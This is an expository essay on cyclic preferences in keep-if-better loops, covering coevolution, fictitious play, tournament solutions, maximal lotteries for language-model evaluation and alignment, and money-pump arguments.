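The result changed when the prey had a camera too. Ordinary evolution now improved both species without falling into cycles. The hall of fame produced a larger improvement against past and future opponents from the same run, but robots evolved without it tended to beat those evolved with it. Results varied a lot between runs, so this is not strong evidence that the hall of fame was harmful, but the larger improvement within its own runs did not make its robots better overall.

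Nolfi and Floreano had expected a long memory to have a drawback, because newcomers face less pressure to beat the current opponent as the hall of fame grows. By generation 100, only about one in ten randomly drawn opponents comes from the last ten generations. Cartlidge points out that the test becomes almost fixed, so the search can get stuck at a local optimum, like any search with a fixed score.

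### Progress against one's own history

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress: local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress against earlier opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. If verdicts are accurate, requiring a challenger to beat all earlier incumbents guarantees historical progress but not global progress. The Go program had also made historical progress after nine rounds of training, since it beat its earlier attackers, but it still lost to a new one.

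The usual way to look for historical progress is a plot that Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced in 1995. After a run, the researcher plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation and shades one grid square for each result. Steady progress should produce a smooth change from dark to light, and a regular cycle diagonal bands.

Real plots are rarely so clear. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) found 22 published plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular pattern of lines and rectangles like tartan. None had regular bands. In their own simulations of rock, paper, scissors, a simple encoding of the players produced bands, with a full cycle about every 40 generations. They also found that irregular cycles and random drift could both produce tartan. A tartan plot therefore suggests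 a lack of steady progress but does not show the reason for it.

The plots also take many contests. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures that fought over a cube for 500 generations. Playing the best of every generation in one population against the best of every generation in the other would have taken 250,000 contests. They used about every tenth generation, which reduced this to 2,500. Sampling this way can miss short-lived changes but still shows long-term trends.

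In one run, the best creature from around generation 110 could beat every sampled opponent, including those that evolved later. But its population replaced it with a creature that scored better against the current opponent by getting closer to the cube. The other population then evolved a way to beat the replacement.

Miconi and Channon then tested creatures against opponents from another run. Some creatures that had beaten every opponent in their own run did much worse than others with perfect records. One population that included creatures with perfect records did rather poorly against outsiders, while a population with no perfect records did better. The comparison involves only two runs, but it shows that a perfect record against opponents from the same run can be misleading.

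Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods on a newer predator-and-prey task, giving each the same computing budget and ten runs. The first used an ordinary hall of fame, the second removed weak opponents from it, and the third had ten populations share one hall of fame. The fourth kept no record of past opponents. It trained robots against ten opponents for 20 generations, tested them against all 80 current opponents, and kept them only if they did better than existing robots.

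The table shows how the best robots from each one did against the best opponents from all four methods. A predator scores more the sooner it catches the prey, and the prey's score is one minus the predator's.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Weak opponents removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Ten populations, shared hall of fame | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Test against unfamiliar opponents | 0.57 | 0.72 |

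The fourth method was also the only one that improved in every phase of the runs. Its test is like testing on held-out data in machine learning, because most of the 80 opponents were not used in the recent training. This extra testing took at most 7,200 contests for every 80,000 used in training. However, the evidence comes from one task, and Nolfi helped develop the winning method.

Another option is to use random opponents, which don't depend on the loop's history. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues note in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* that simple evolution against random strategies has generalised better than competitive coevolution. Nolfi and Pagliuca object that random opponents never get stronger, so a player can't learn to beat strong opponents by playing against them.

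### Larger populations and the direction of drift

Funes and Pujals studied two extensions of their loop for candidates that are pairs of numbers. In one, several challengers that have beaten the incumbent play one another, and the one with the most wins becomes the new incumbent. In the other, a challenger must beat a fixed number of recent incumbents. Both can correct a drift in the wrong direction.

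Suppose the winning changes fill two large slices, one spanning 80 degrees to the upper right of the incumbent and one spanning 70 degrees to the lower right, and a small slice to the left. A 30-degree gap of losing changes separates the two large slices. The basic loop takes steps from both large slices, so its average step points into the gap, and early incumbents beat later ones. With enough challengers in the competition, the winner nearly always comes from the middle of the largest slice. The average step is then a winning change, and later incumbents beat early ones.

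The correction works only if one slice is the largest. If the upper and lower slices are the same size, as in the earlier example of a deceiving game, the winner comes from each equally often, so the average step still points into the gap however many challengers compete.

Neither extension helps in a perfectly balanced game, where three equal slices are evenly spaced around the incumbent. Turning the whole picture by a third of a circle leaves the result of every comparison unchanged, so a rule based only on comparisons can't favour one slice over another, and the average step is zero for any number of challengers or remembered incumbents. In the idealised spinning-top games, a large enough population gets past the cycles, but only because those games include players stronger than those in the cycles.

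Even when the correction works, the loop explores only the direction of the largest slice. Funes and Pujals suggest selecting some challengers with lower win rates, because these tend to come from the smaller slices.

### Averaging over past choices

A loop can look for the best reply to all the old incumbents on average, instead of requiring a challenger to beat each one. This is the idea of fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) describes it as a best response to how often the opponent has used each strategy. In the self-play version, the player responds to the record of its own past strategies.

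Suppose the player starts with rock and keeps the current choice when two replies are equally good. Paper is the best reply to rock. After one round of paper, the record is half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best reply, because it beats rock and ties with paper, while scissors wins and loses equally often. Scissors becomes the better reply only after three rounds of paper.

Each row of the table ends just before the choice changes. The last column is the best reply's win rate against the record minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

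| Choice | Rounds in a row | Total rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Lead of best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Paper | 3 | 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 50 |
| Scissors | 6 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Rock | 9 | 19 | 53% | 16% | 32% | 21 |
| Paper | 12 | 31 | 32% | 48% | 19% | 16 |
| Scissors | 15 | 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 13 |
| Rock | 18 | 64 | 44% | 23% | 33% | 11 |

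The player cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever, playing each move for three rounds longer than the one before. But each move's share of the record approaches a third. After about 10,000 rounds, each share is within one percentage point of a third, and the best reply leads by less than one point.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if each player in a finite game of this kind keeps choosing the best reply to the other's past choices, the averages of their choices become harder and harder to exploit, even if the current choices never settle. Contests between two candidates are zero-sum if a win for one counts as a loss for the other, so the theorem applies to any finite record of such contests, cyclic or not.

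The loop therefore has to output its whole record of candidates rather than just the latest one. A game-playing system can do this by choosing one of its old versions at random before each game. This doesn't work for someone who needs a single essay or design.

A hall of fame that draws old opponents at random and rewards the best average result uses almost the same rule as fictitious play, so it may slow a cycle without ending it. In Nolfi and Floreano's runs, strategies lasted longer with the hall of fame, but 100 generations may be too few to tell a slower cycle from a strategy that has settled.

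Policy-space response oracles reach a good mixture in fewer steps. The method keeps a population of versions, plays them against one another, and calculates a mixture of them, often a Nash equilibrium. It then trains a new version to beat that mixture and adds it to the population. Zhang and colleagues' survey works through rock, paper, scissors with the double oracle, an earlier form of the method that finds exact best replies:

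1. The population contains only rock, and the best reply is paper.
2. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play only paper, so the best reply is scissors.
3. The equilibrium of all three is a third of each, and nothing beats it.

Three versions are enough here, whereas fictitious play could still be exploited by 11 points after 64 rounds. In larger games, reinforcement learning has to find the replies, and if it misses one that beats the mixture, the mixture will wrongly look unbeatable. The method also produces a mixture rather than a single best version.

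### When the averages never settle

Robinson's guarantee does not extend to games that are not zero-sum. Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample in 1964, which amounts to rock, paper, scissors where the winner gets one point and a player who draws or loses gets nothing. The best reply is now whatever beats the opponent's most frequent choice so far.

Suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with paper, and both keep their current choice when replies tie. The first player switches to scissors, which beats paper. The second player eventually switches to rock, then the first switches to paper, and so on. After the first round, successive pairs of choices last 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66 and 98 rounds. Each pair eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before.

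In the zero-sum game, each phase was only three rounds longer than the last, so the latest phase made up a shrinking part of the record. Here, it always makes up about a third, and each choice's share of the record keeps swinging between roughly 13% and 59%. The game still has an equilibrium, in which each choice is played a third of the time, but this process does not reach it.

The players earn more this way than at the equilibrium, because one of them scores in every round, while at the equilibrium a third of the rounds would be draws. The counterexample matters for systems where two sides have separate goals, because one side's loss need not equal the other's gain.

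### The cost in comparisons

The table shows the number of comparisons needed for 100 accepted changes under each rule. It counts one comparison per pair of candidates and excludes comparisons with rejected challengers.

| Acceptance rule | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Beat the incumbent, with or without a required margin | 100 |
| Face up to ten earlier incumbents, including the current one | 955 |
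| Beat every earlier incumbent | 5,050 |
| Win a round robin among ten challengers that all beat the incumbent | 5,500 |
| Train against a mixture, with all versions compared | 5,050 |

Requiring the challenger to win by a margin doesn't add pairs to compare, but each comparison needs more games or judges to measure the margin reliably. If every comparison takes 400 games, as in AlphaGo Zero's test, the basic loop needs 40,000 games for its 100 accepted changes, and comparing every pair of versions takes about two million.

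When a challenger has to beat every earlier incumbent, the test can stop at the first loss, so rejecting a bad challenger may take only one comparison. A rule based on average results usually needs more comparisons before it can reject a challenger. A stricter hall of fame, which Björn Olsson proposed in 2001 for two competing populations, can also save work. According to Cartlidge, it admits a newcomer only if the newcomer beats all current opponents and everyone in the opponents' hall of fame, so the halls stay small.

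Running the basic loop and checking its history afterwards takes far fewer comparisons. For 100 accepted changes, comparing the starting candidate and every tenth incumbent after it with one another takes 55 comparisons. This would probably reveal a long decline, but it could miss a cycle that starts and ends between two of the sampled incumbents.

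## Choosing a winner from a cyclic record

When a keep-if-better loop runs out of time or money, people usually take the candidate it holds at the end. That works if there is a Condorcet winner and the proposer has offered it. Otherwise, the last incumbent depends largely on when the loop stopped and which challengers were proposed.

The four-candidate record from earlier shows how bad this choice can be:

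- a beats b and c
- b beats c and d
- c beats d
- d beats a

If the proposer offers all candidates equally often, a loop that stops at a random moment returns c one time in ten, even though b beats both c and d, the only candidate that c beats. The loop keeps going back to c because each step uses only one comparison, and c wins when the loop holds d and the proposer offers c.

The complete record allows a better choice. A tournament solution is a rule that takes a record of who beats whom and returns one or more winners. The rules in the table all return the Condorcet winner alone if there is one, but their results differ for this example.

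| Rule | Winners in the example |
|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d |
| Uncovered set, Banks set and bipartisan set | a, b, d |
| Copeland score | a, b |
| Largest share of the loop's time | a |

A rule that uses only which candidate beats which cannot always narrow the choice to one. In rock, paper, scissors, any argument for rock applies equally to paper and scissors, so the rule has to return all three.

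### Counting wins

A candidate's Copeland score is the number of candidates it beats. In the example, a and b score 2, while c and d score 1.

The Copeland score also shows how close a candidate is to being a Condorcet winner. If d's win over a were a mistake, a would be the Condorcet winner, and if a's win over b were a mistake, b would be. Two verdicts would have to be wrong for c or d to be the Condorcet winner. Choosing a or b therefore makes sense if a wrong verdict may have caused the cycle.

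The Copeland score has a weakness in that it depends on how many similar candidates are in the record. Both b and c lose to a and beat d, so c could be a slightly worse version of b. If we remove c, the other three form a cycle and tie with one win each. Adding c gives a and b one more win each and d another loss, so d stops being a winner only because the record contains two versions of b. This could easily happen in practice, because a keep-if-better loop tends to produce many variations of the same candidate.

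The share of time the loop holds each candidate has the same problem. Without c, the loop would hold a, b and d for a third of the time each. A property that Brandt and colleagues call composition-consistency rules out such effects. The uncovered, Banks and bipartisan sets have this property, but the Copeland score and the share of time do not.

### The uncovered set

A candidate x covers y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the candidates that no other candidate covers. In the example, b covers c, and that is the only case of covering. For instance, a beats b but does not cover it, because b beats d and a does not.

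The main argument for the uncovered set concerns panels of judges who each rank all the candidates and decide every pair by majority. With such a panel, the uncovered set never includes a candidate that every judge considers worse than some other candidate. If every judge prefers x to y, then x beats y. Any judge who prefers y to a third candidate z must also prefer x to z, so x beats everything that y beats and therefore covers y. In Miller's version of this record, all three voters prefer b to c, and the uncovered set leaves out c. According to Brandt and colleagues, any rule that guarantees the exclusion of such candidates must choose from within the uncovered set.

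Equivalently, a candidate is uncovered if, for every rival, it beats either that rival or another candidate that does. In the example, d beats a, and a beats b and c, so d is uncovered. But c does not qualify, because it beats only d, and d does not beat b. Graph theorists call an uncovered candidate a king. *A King for Almost Everyone* (2026) notes that every candidate with the highest Copeland score is a king, so a Copeland winner is always uncovered.

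The uncovered set often leaves many candidates to choose from. If a coin flip decides each pair, the set almost always contains every candidate once the record is large. It can also keep a candidate with few wins, such as d, which beats only a.

### The Banks set and the strict loop

The Banks set has a direct connection to keep-if-better loops. Call a set of candidates a chain if their results against one another contain no cycle, so that they have a consistent order. A chain is complete if adding any other candidate would create a cycle. The Banks set contains the top candidate of every complete chain. The example has three:

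- a, b, c, with a on top
- b, c, d, with b on top
- d, a, with d on top

No complete chain has c on top, because c beats only d, and b beats them both. We could always add b above them.

Suppose a loop accepts a challenger only if it beats every incumbent so far, and runs until no such challenger is left. Each incumbent beats all the earlier ones, so the incumbents form a chain with the last one on top. We may be able to add other candidates to this chain, but none can go above the last incumbent, because a candidate placed there would have to beat every incumbent, and none does. The last incumbent therefore stays on top when we extend the chain until no more candidates fit, so it is in the Banks set.

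The loop can also reach every member of the Banks set. If it starts with the bottom candidate of a complete chain, and the proposer offers the others from the bottom up, the loop accepts each one and stops at the top.

In the example, the strict loop's result depends only on the starting candidate, whatever order the proposer uses afterwards. The loop ends at d if it starts at a, at a if it starts at b or c, and at b if it starts at d. It never ends at c, but an ordinary loop that goes through the list once does so in two of the 24 possible orders.

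The strict loop needs only one pass through the list, because a challenger that has lost to a past incumbent can never qualify later. The operations researcher Olivier Hudry described this procedure in 2004 as a quick way to find a member of the Banks set. But the loop must consider the whole list. If it starts at d, accepts c and stops before the proposer offers b, it ends outside the Banks set.

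The result also assumes fixed verdicts and a finite list of candidates. If the proposer can always write another prompt, you can never be sure that no qualifying challenger is left.

It's easy to find one member of the Banks set, but it can be very hard to tell whether a particular candidate belongs to it. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that computing the set is NP-hard even if the record comes from majority votes among only five voters, so computer scientists do not expect a fast method that works for every record. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) measures how secure a winner is by the number of verdicts that would have to change for it to lose its place, and computing that number for a Banks winner is also NP-hard. In the four-candidate record, changing one verdict is enough to remove a and d, because if b beat a, b would be the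 Condorcet winner.

### Maximal lotteries and the bipartisan set

Voting theorists call the Nash equilibrium mixture, which no rival beats on average, a maximal lottery. In the example, the mixture gives a, b and d a third each:

| Rival | Beats | Loses to | Rival's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | d | even |
| b | d | a | even |
| d | a | b | even |
| c | d | a and b | loses two times in three |

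If every pair has a winner and only the direction of each win counts, there is exactly one maximal lottery. The bipartisan set contains the candidates with a positive probability in this lottery, which are a, b and d in the example. It is usually more selective than the Banks set. When a coin flip decides each pair and the number of candidates is odd, the bipartisan set contains half of them on average.

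If we add an exact copy of a candidate, the two share its probability in the maximal lottery, and the other candidates' probabilities also stay the same. Removing c from the example does not change the lottery, because c had probability zero. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a maximal lottery efficiently. The calculation can use the size of each margin or only its direction.

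But a higher probability does not mean a better candidate. In the earlier cycle, B beats A by 3, C beats B by 2, and A beats C by 1, so the maximal lottery gives A 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2. If B improves and beats A by 5, with the other margins unchanged, the lottery becomes 1/4 for A, 1/8 for B and 5/8 for C. B's probability falls even though B has improved, and C's rises because C beats B. Picking the most likely candidate from the lottery could therefore penalize an improvement.

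### An urn that approaches the maximal lottery

One can get close to a maximal lottery without ever calculating it. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a process that uses an urn of balls, each labelled with a candidate. Several balls can have the same label. A small number r, called the mutation rate, sets how often a ball gets a random label. In each round:

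1. With probability 1 − r, draw two balls at random and have a randomly chosen voter pick the candidate she prefers. That candidate wins the round. Relabel the losing ball with the winner's name and put both balls back.
2. Otherwise, draw one ball, give it the label of a randomly chosen candidate, and put it back.

Brandl and Brandt prove that the urn's contents are close to a maximal lottery in nearly all rounds in the long run, whatever the urn contains at the start. The same is true of the proportions in which candidates win rounds. The mutation rate must be positive but small enough, where "small enough" depends on how close we want the urn to be and in what share of rounds. The urn must then contain enough balls for the chosen mutation rate.

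Without random relabelling, one candidate would eventually take over the whole urn permanently by chance. If the mutation rate is positive but too small for the number of balls, the urn still spends most rounds filled with a single candidate, because chance soon removes the lost candidates that relabelling brings back.

The theorem requires each voter's preferences to stay fixed, but they can be cyclic. In a variant of the process, a majority vote rather than one random voter decides each comparison. For the four-candidate record, the urn would then settle with about a third of its balls for each of a, b and d, and only a few for c.

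In an ordinary loop, the proposer has to know the mixture in advance. The urn process avoids this because it draws both contestants from the urn, whose contents move towards the mixture as the process runs.

In one simulation, Brandl and Brandt used three candidates in a cycle, each preferred to the next by two thirds of the voters. The urn held 5,000 balls, all with the same label at the start, and the mutation rate was 4%. Over 500,000 rounds, the urn approached an equal split among the three candidates and then stayed close to it most of the time. The process can be much faster if there is a Condorcet winner. In a run with 50 balls, the Condorcet winner had at least 90% of them from round 177 on, except in three rounds. By round 177, only 160 of the 900 voters had been consulted.

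For most keep-if-better loops, the urn would be an expensive way to choose a winner. Three candidates form only three pairs, so comparing each pair a few hundred times and calculating the lottery would be far cheaper. At WATERFALL's price of about 33 cents per comparison, the simulation with 5,000 balls would have cost on the order of $100,000. The urn makes more sense when many voters each answer an occasional question and their preferences may change. Brandl and Brandt also acknowledge that any finite run may choose poor candidates in a significant share of rounds.

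### When one answer is needed

A set of three winners may not help someone who needs a single essay or design. They then have to choose among the three using information outside the record of wins, such as the cost of each candidate or a new test. The set is still useful because it rules out c, which an ordinary loop might have returned.

Another option is to use the mixture itself. A company with several language models could choose one at random for each request. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that a single language model is already a mixture, since it gives each possible response a probability. The usual way to train a model on human preferences is to fit a score to people's pairwise choices and then train the model to produce high-scoring responses. If the preferences form a symmetric cycle, all the responses should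 get the same score, but small accidents of training will put one slightly ahead, and the model will favour it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery. The method trains the model to do well in pairwise comparisons with rival models instead of maximising a score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it matches a maximal lottery exactly for a single prompt with a finite list of responses if training has no regularisation. Developers often use regularisation to keep the model close to the original.

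A mixture guarantees only that a rival chosen before the draw won't, on average, win more than it loses. Whichever candidate we draw from a, b and d, one of the other two beats it, so a rival chosen after the draw can always win. If we draw once and use the result forever, we lose most of this protection, because everyone can then see which candidate we drew.

### Which judges and which candidates

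The maximal lottery can change sharply when the mix of judges changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example with three language models and two groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. Model 1 also beats model 3 among English speakers, but model 3 beats model 1 among Spanish speakers, which creates a cycle. All the margins are the same size.

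If English speakers have 51% of the weight, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If they have 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and model 1's probability falls to about 49.5%. Model 3 also gets about 49.5%, and model 2 gets about 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues found a related problem in data from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The maximal lottery for all users put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did noticeably worse with some language groups. Their proposed robust lottery maximises the worst-case win rate over a range of possible user mixes. When they allowed any mix of the language groups, the robust lottery spread its weight over four models, which improved the worst group's result and modestly lowered the results of the groups that had done best. The method requires knowing the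 groups in advance, and LMArena's public data identified users only by the language of their prompts.

The winner can also depend on which other candidates are in the record. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But across all comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a score based on average results picks red. Without green, which nobody ranks first, the same score would pick blue. The maximal lottery picks blue in both cases.

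These rules can choose well among the candidates a loop has found, but no rule can show how those candidates would do against ones nobody has generated. In a record of only KataGo and human amateurs, KataGo is the Condorcet winner. Adding the adversarial Go program creates a cycle that includes all of them, and KataGo is then no longer the only winner under any of these rules that looks only at who beats whom.

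### The cost of a complete record

A complete record of n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 candidates and 499,500 for 1,000. Checking for a Condorcet winner takes far fewer. A knockout tournament leaves one survivor after n − 1 comparisons, and only this survivor can be the Condorcet winner. We then compare it with every candidate it has not yet met. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) gives the worst-case total as 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2, which is 192 for 100 candidates and 1,989 for 1,000. This check is a sensible first step because all the rules agree if there is a Condorcet winner.

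If no candidate beats all the others, choosing a winner can take many more comparisons. Dey proves that finding all the Copeland winners can require every comparison. Suppose only one comparison remains, and one of its two possible results would give every candidate the same number of wins. That result would make everyone a Copeland winner, while the other would leave one candidate with fewer wins than the rest, so that candidate would not be a winner. For the uncovered, Banks and bipartisan sets, the worst-case number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of candidates, though all these rules need fewer if the top cycle is small.

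Finding just one uncovered candidate takes fewer comparisons. *A King for Almost Everyone* reports that the best possible method without randomness needs between n^(4/3) and n^(3/2) comparisons, ignoring constant factors. For 1,000 candidates, these figures are 10,000 and about 32,000. If the method can use randomness to choose which pairs to compare, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n.

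These rules need comparisons between old incumbents, but a loop's log usually lacks them. Counting the missing results as draws does not show which incumbent would have won.

In *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, Alqithami (2026) tries to estimate the top cycle and the uncovered set from incomplete and noisy records. The usual definitions are hard to use for training a neural network because a set can change abruptly when a win rate crosses 50%. Alqithami replaces the yes-or-no verdicts with numbers between 0 and 1 and smooths the rules, so each candidate's membership score changes gradually. One can then train a network to predict win rates that lead to the right set.

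If no comparisons have been made and every win rate is set to 50%, each candidate gets an uncovered-set score of 5/8, so a cut-off of one half would accept every candidate without evidence. Smoothing can also score a narrow winner below another candidate. Suppose a beats each of b and c with probability 50.1%, and b beats c with probability 90%. Then a is the Condorcet winner, but b gets a higher score at the smoothing level used in the experiments.

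Alqithami tested the method on artificial records of 24 candidates, looking at those where the uncovered set had between 2 and 23 members. The measure was F1, which is 1 if the predicted set is exactly right and 0 if it shares no members with the true set. With equal computing budgets, choosing the set by the smooth scores did no better than using networks that predicted membership directly. A second version trained with the smooth scores but applied the ordinary definition of the uncovered set to the predicted win rates at the end. Its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the direct networks, but it found the exact set only 1.2% of the time, less often than the direct networks.

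On 36 records of human rankings, with only 10% of the rankings available, the learned methods did not beat simpler ones based on counts of wins. Applying the ordinary definition of the uncovered set to the raw counts found the exact set 80% of the time, more often than any other method tested. But 33 of the 36 records had only one uncovered candidate, so they are a weak test of how well any method handles cycles. Alqithami has not tested the method on the verdicts of language-model judges. For now, someone with a small set of old incumbents would probably do better to make the missing comparisons than to train a network to guess the winners.

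## When a cycle can be exploited

A loop that goes around a cycle wastes effort, but usually nobody profits from it. Someone who knows about the cycle can profit if they can choose the challengers and charge for each replacement. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together return the victim to the starting point with less money.

### Mr. S. and the three jobs

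Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, published the first example, and credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A university department offers Mr. S. three jobs:

- full professor at $5,000
- associate professor at $5,500
- assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers full professor to associate professor, because the prestige outweighs a $500 difference in salary, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the extra $1,000 in salary outweighs the prestige. The department head lets him swap the assistant job for the associate one, and then the associate job for the full professorship, for $25 each. The department head then offers him the assistant job again for a further payment. If that also costs $25, he ends up with the job he started with and $75 less.

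Davidson and colleagues object to these preferences before they introduce the trades. They define a rational choice as picking an option to which no other is preferred. Mr. S. has no such option among his three jobs, which means the jobs have no Condorcet winner.

### How much a trader can take

In the earlier cycle, B beats A by 3, C beats B by 2, and A beats C by 1. If these margins are in dollars, the comparator accepts B in place of A for any fee below $3. A trader can therefore start with a loop that holds A and sell it B for $2.99, then C for $1.99, then A again for $0.99. The trader collects $5.97 per lap, or $597 over 100 laps. Differences in score cancel out over a lap, so the margins' $6 total comes entirely from their circular part, which is $2 per pair.

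A trader who can pay as well as charge can profit even when the verdicts contain no cycle. In the earlier variant where C beats B by 4 and A by 1, the verdicts are consistent and rank C first. The trader can sell B for $2.99 and then C for $3.99, but can't charge for the move from C back to A. If the comparator treats money the same way in both directions, though, it will accept A with a payment of $1.01, so the trader makes $5.97 per lap.

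If a comparator puts a price on every swap and always trades at that price, the margins must add up to zero around every closed loop to prevent a money pump. Otherwise, a trader can profit by going around a loop in the direction that makes the sum positive. As Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, a single utility function can reproduce all the margins if and only if every loop sums to zero.

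### What the pump needs

The simple pump, in which the trader only charges fees, has four requirements:

1. The trader controls which challengers the loop receives.
2. The comparator weighs a candidate's advantage against a price.
3. The trader can offer a candidate again after the loop has replaced it.
4. Past trades have no effect on the next decision.

A keep-if-better loop always meets the last requirement, because it stores only the incumbent. Philosophers have to assume something similar about people. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this assumption decision-tree separability, meaning that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this is very restrictive. The objection is fair for people, but the assumption is true of the basic loop.

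The trader can easily offer an old candidate again if it is a prompt or program, by pasting in an exact copy. This is harder with living things, such as the yeast, whose ancestors had to be retrieved from a freezer.

Many loops fail the second requirement because the comparator only picks the better of two texts and has no money to spend. But a small flaw added at each swap can take the place of a payment. Suppose each challenger contains all the advertising in the incumbent plus one new line, and the comparator accepts the extra line whenever it prefers the rest of the text. After ten laps around a cycle of three texts, the loop holds A with 30 lines of advertising. The comparator would reject this version if it were compared directly with the original A, but the loop only compares texts that differ by one line of advertising.

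*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that an agent may refuse to pay any price for a swap, however small. This protects a loop only if it is true at every step of the cycle. If the agent will pay at even one step, the trader can offer the other swaps for free and still profit on every lap.

A trader who collects a fee for each accepted change can profit from a cycle of three even if a random proposer picks the challengers, because every accepted change goes the same way around the cycle. If the proposer offers the two other candidates equally often, half the challengers win, so the fees arrive half as fast as they would if the trader picked the challengers. Control over the challengers matters more when a fourth candidate beats the other three, because a random proposer would eventually offer that candidate and end the cycle, while a trader would never offer it.

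Noise can make the loop exploitable even without a cycle. Suppose A and B are equally good, the loop decides each swap by a single contest, and a small fee for swapping lowers the challenger's chance of winning to 45%. A trader who always offers the candidate the loop doesn't hold collects about 45 fees per 100 offers. If the challenger had to win at least seven of eight contests, the trader would collect only about two. Repeating the contests works here because the fee makes the challenger slightly worse than the incumbent. In a true cycle, the challenger is better even after the fee, so repetition doesn't stop the trader from collecting fees.

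### Three kinds of loss

Other losses can look like a money pump in a loop's log. One way to tell them apart is to compare the candidate and money the owner had at the start with the candidate and money the owner has at the end.

| Loss | Who gains | Comparator's verdict on start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Money pump | The trader | Prefers the start |
| Wasted effort | Nobody, or whoever sells the comparisons | Same candidate |
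| Decline in something the comparator ignores | Usually nobody | Often prefers the end |

A cycle can waste the loop owner's money even when no trader exploits it. The earlier run of 1,500 rounds, which only went around its cycle, would have cost about $495 at WATERFALL's price of 33 cents per comparison. The owner pays for each comparison even if the loop rejects the challenger, so this cost doesn't depend on the verdicts, whereas a trader's fees do.

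The third kind of loss doesn't need a cycle. Suppose a judge compares two prompts by their outputs without seeing what they cost to run, and each accepted prompt costs 5% more than the last. After 50 accepted changes, the prompt costs more than 11 times as much as the original. The judge's verdicts may be transitive, and the final outputs may be the best. Removing cycles would not prevent this loss, but showing the judge the cost might.

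### Seeing the pump coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that someone who foresees the money pump can refuse to trade. Gustafsson shows how this works using backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Suppose an agent holds A and knows that it will get three offers: B, then C, then A again for a small fee. If it held C at the last offer, it would pay for A. Accepting C would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, which is worse than keeping B. So the agent takes B and refuses the other two offers.

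Rabinowicz (2000) answers with a more persistent trader in *Money Pump with Foresight*. In the version that Gustafsson analyses, the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, making at most three offers in total. If the agent refuses C at the second offer, the trader offers C again at the third, and the agent accepts because no offers are left. If the agent instead accepts C at the second offer, it ends with A minus the fee, which it prefers to C. Refusing B at the start also leaves it with C. The agent therefore accepts all three trades and pays the fee, even though it foresaw the trader's offers.

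That argument has a weak point, because it assumes that the agent still trusts its own future rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with trades that end as soon as the agent does what backward induction recommends. Gustafsson's book gives a pump of this type. The agent holds A, and the trader makes these offers in order, stopping when the agent accepts one:

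1. Pay a small fee to keep A.
2. Swap A for C.
3. Swap A for B.

At the third offer, the agent would take B. At the second, it is therefore effectively choosing between C and B, and it would take C. At the first, it is effectively choosing between A minus the fee and C, so it pays the fee. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. In a longer version, the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

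A keep-if-better loop does better here than the agent with foresight. It rejects the first offer because A beats A minus a fee, rejects the second because A beats C, and accepts the third because B beats A. It ends with B and pays nothing. Not looking ahead protects the loop from this pump, but it also lets the simple and persistent pumps exploit it.

### Sticking to a plan

In his 1990 book on dynamic choice, Edward McClennen defends another reply, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan, such as refusing every trade, and follows it even when a later offer looks better. Rabinowicz accepts that a trader cannot exploit such an agent.

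Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent follows the plan while preferring to break it, he considers this irrational. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, this amounts to conceding that the original preferences were the problem. And if adopting the plan makes the agent unable to accept later offers, the agent has an option that the original problem did not include, and that option could come at a high price.

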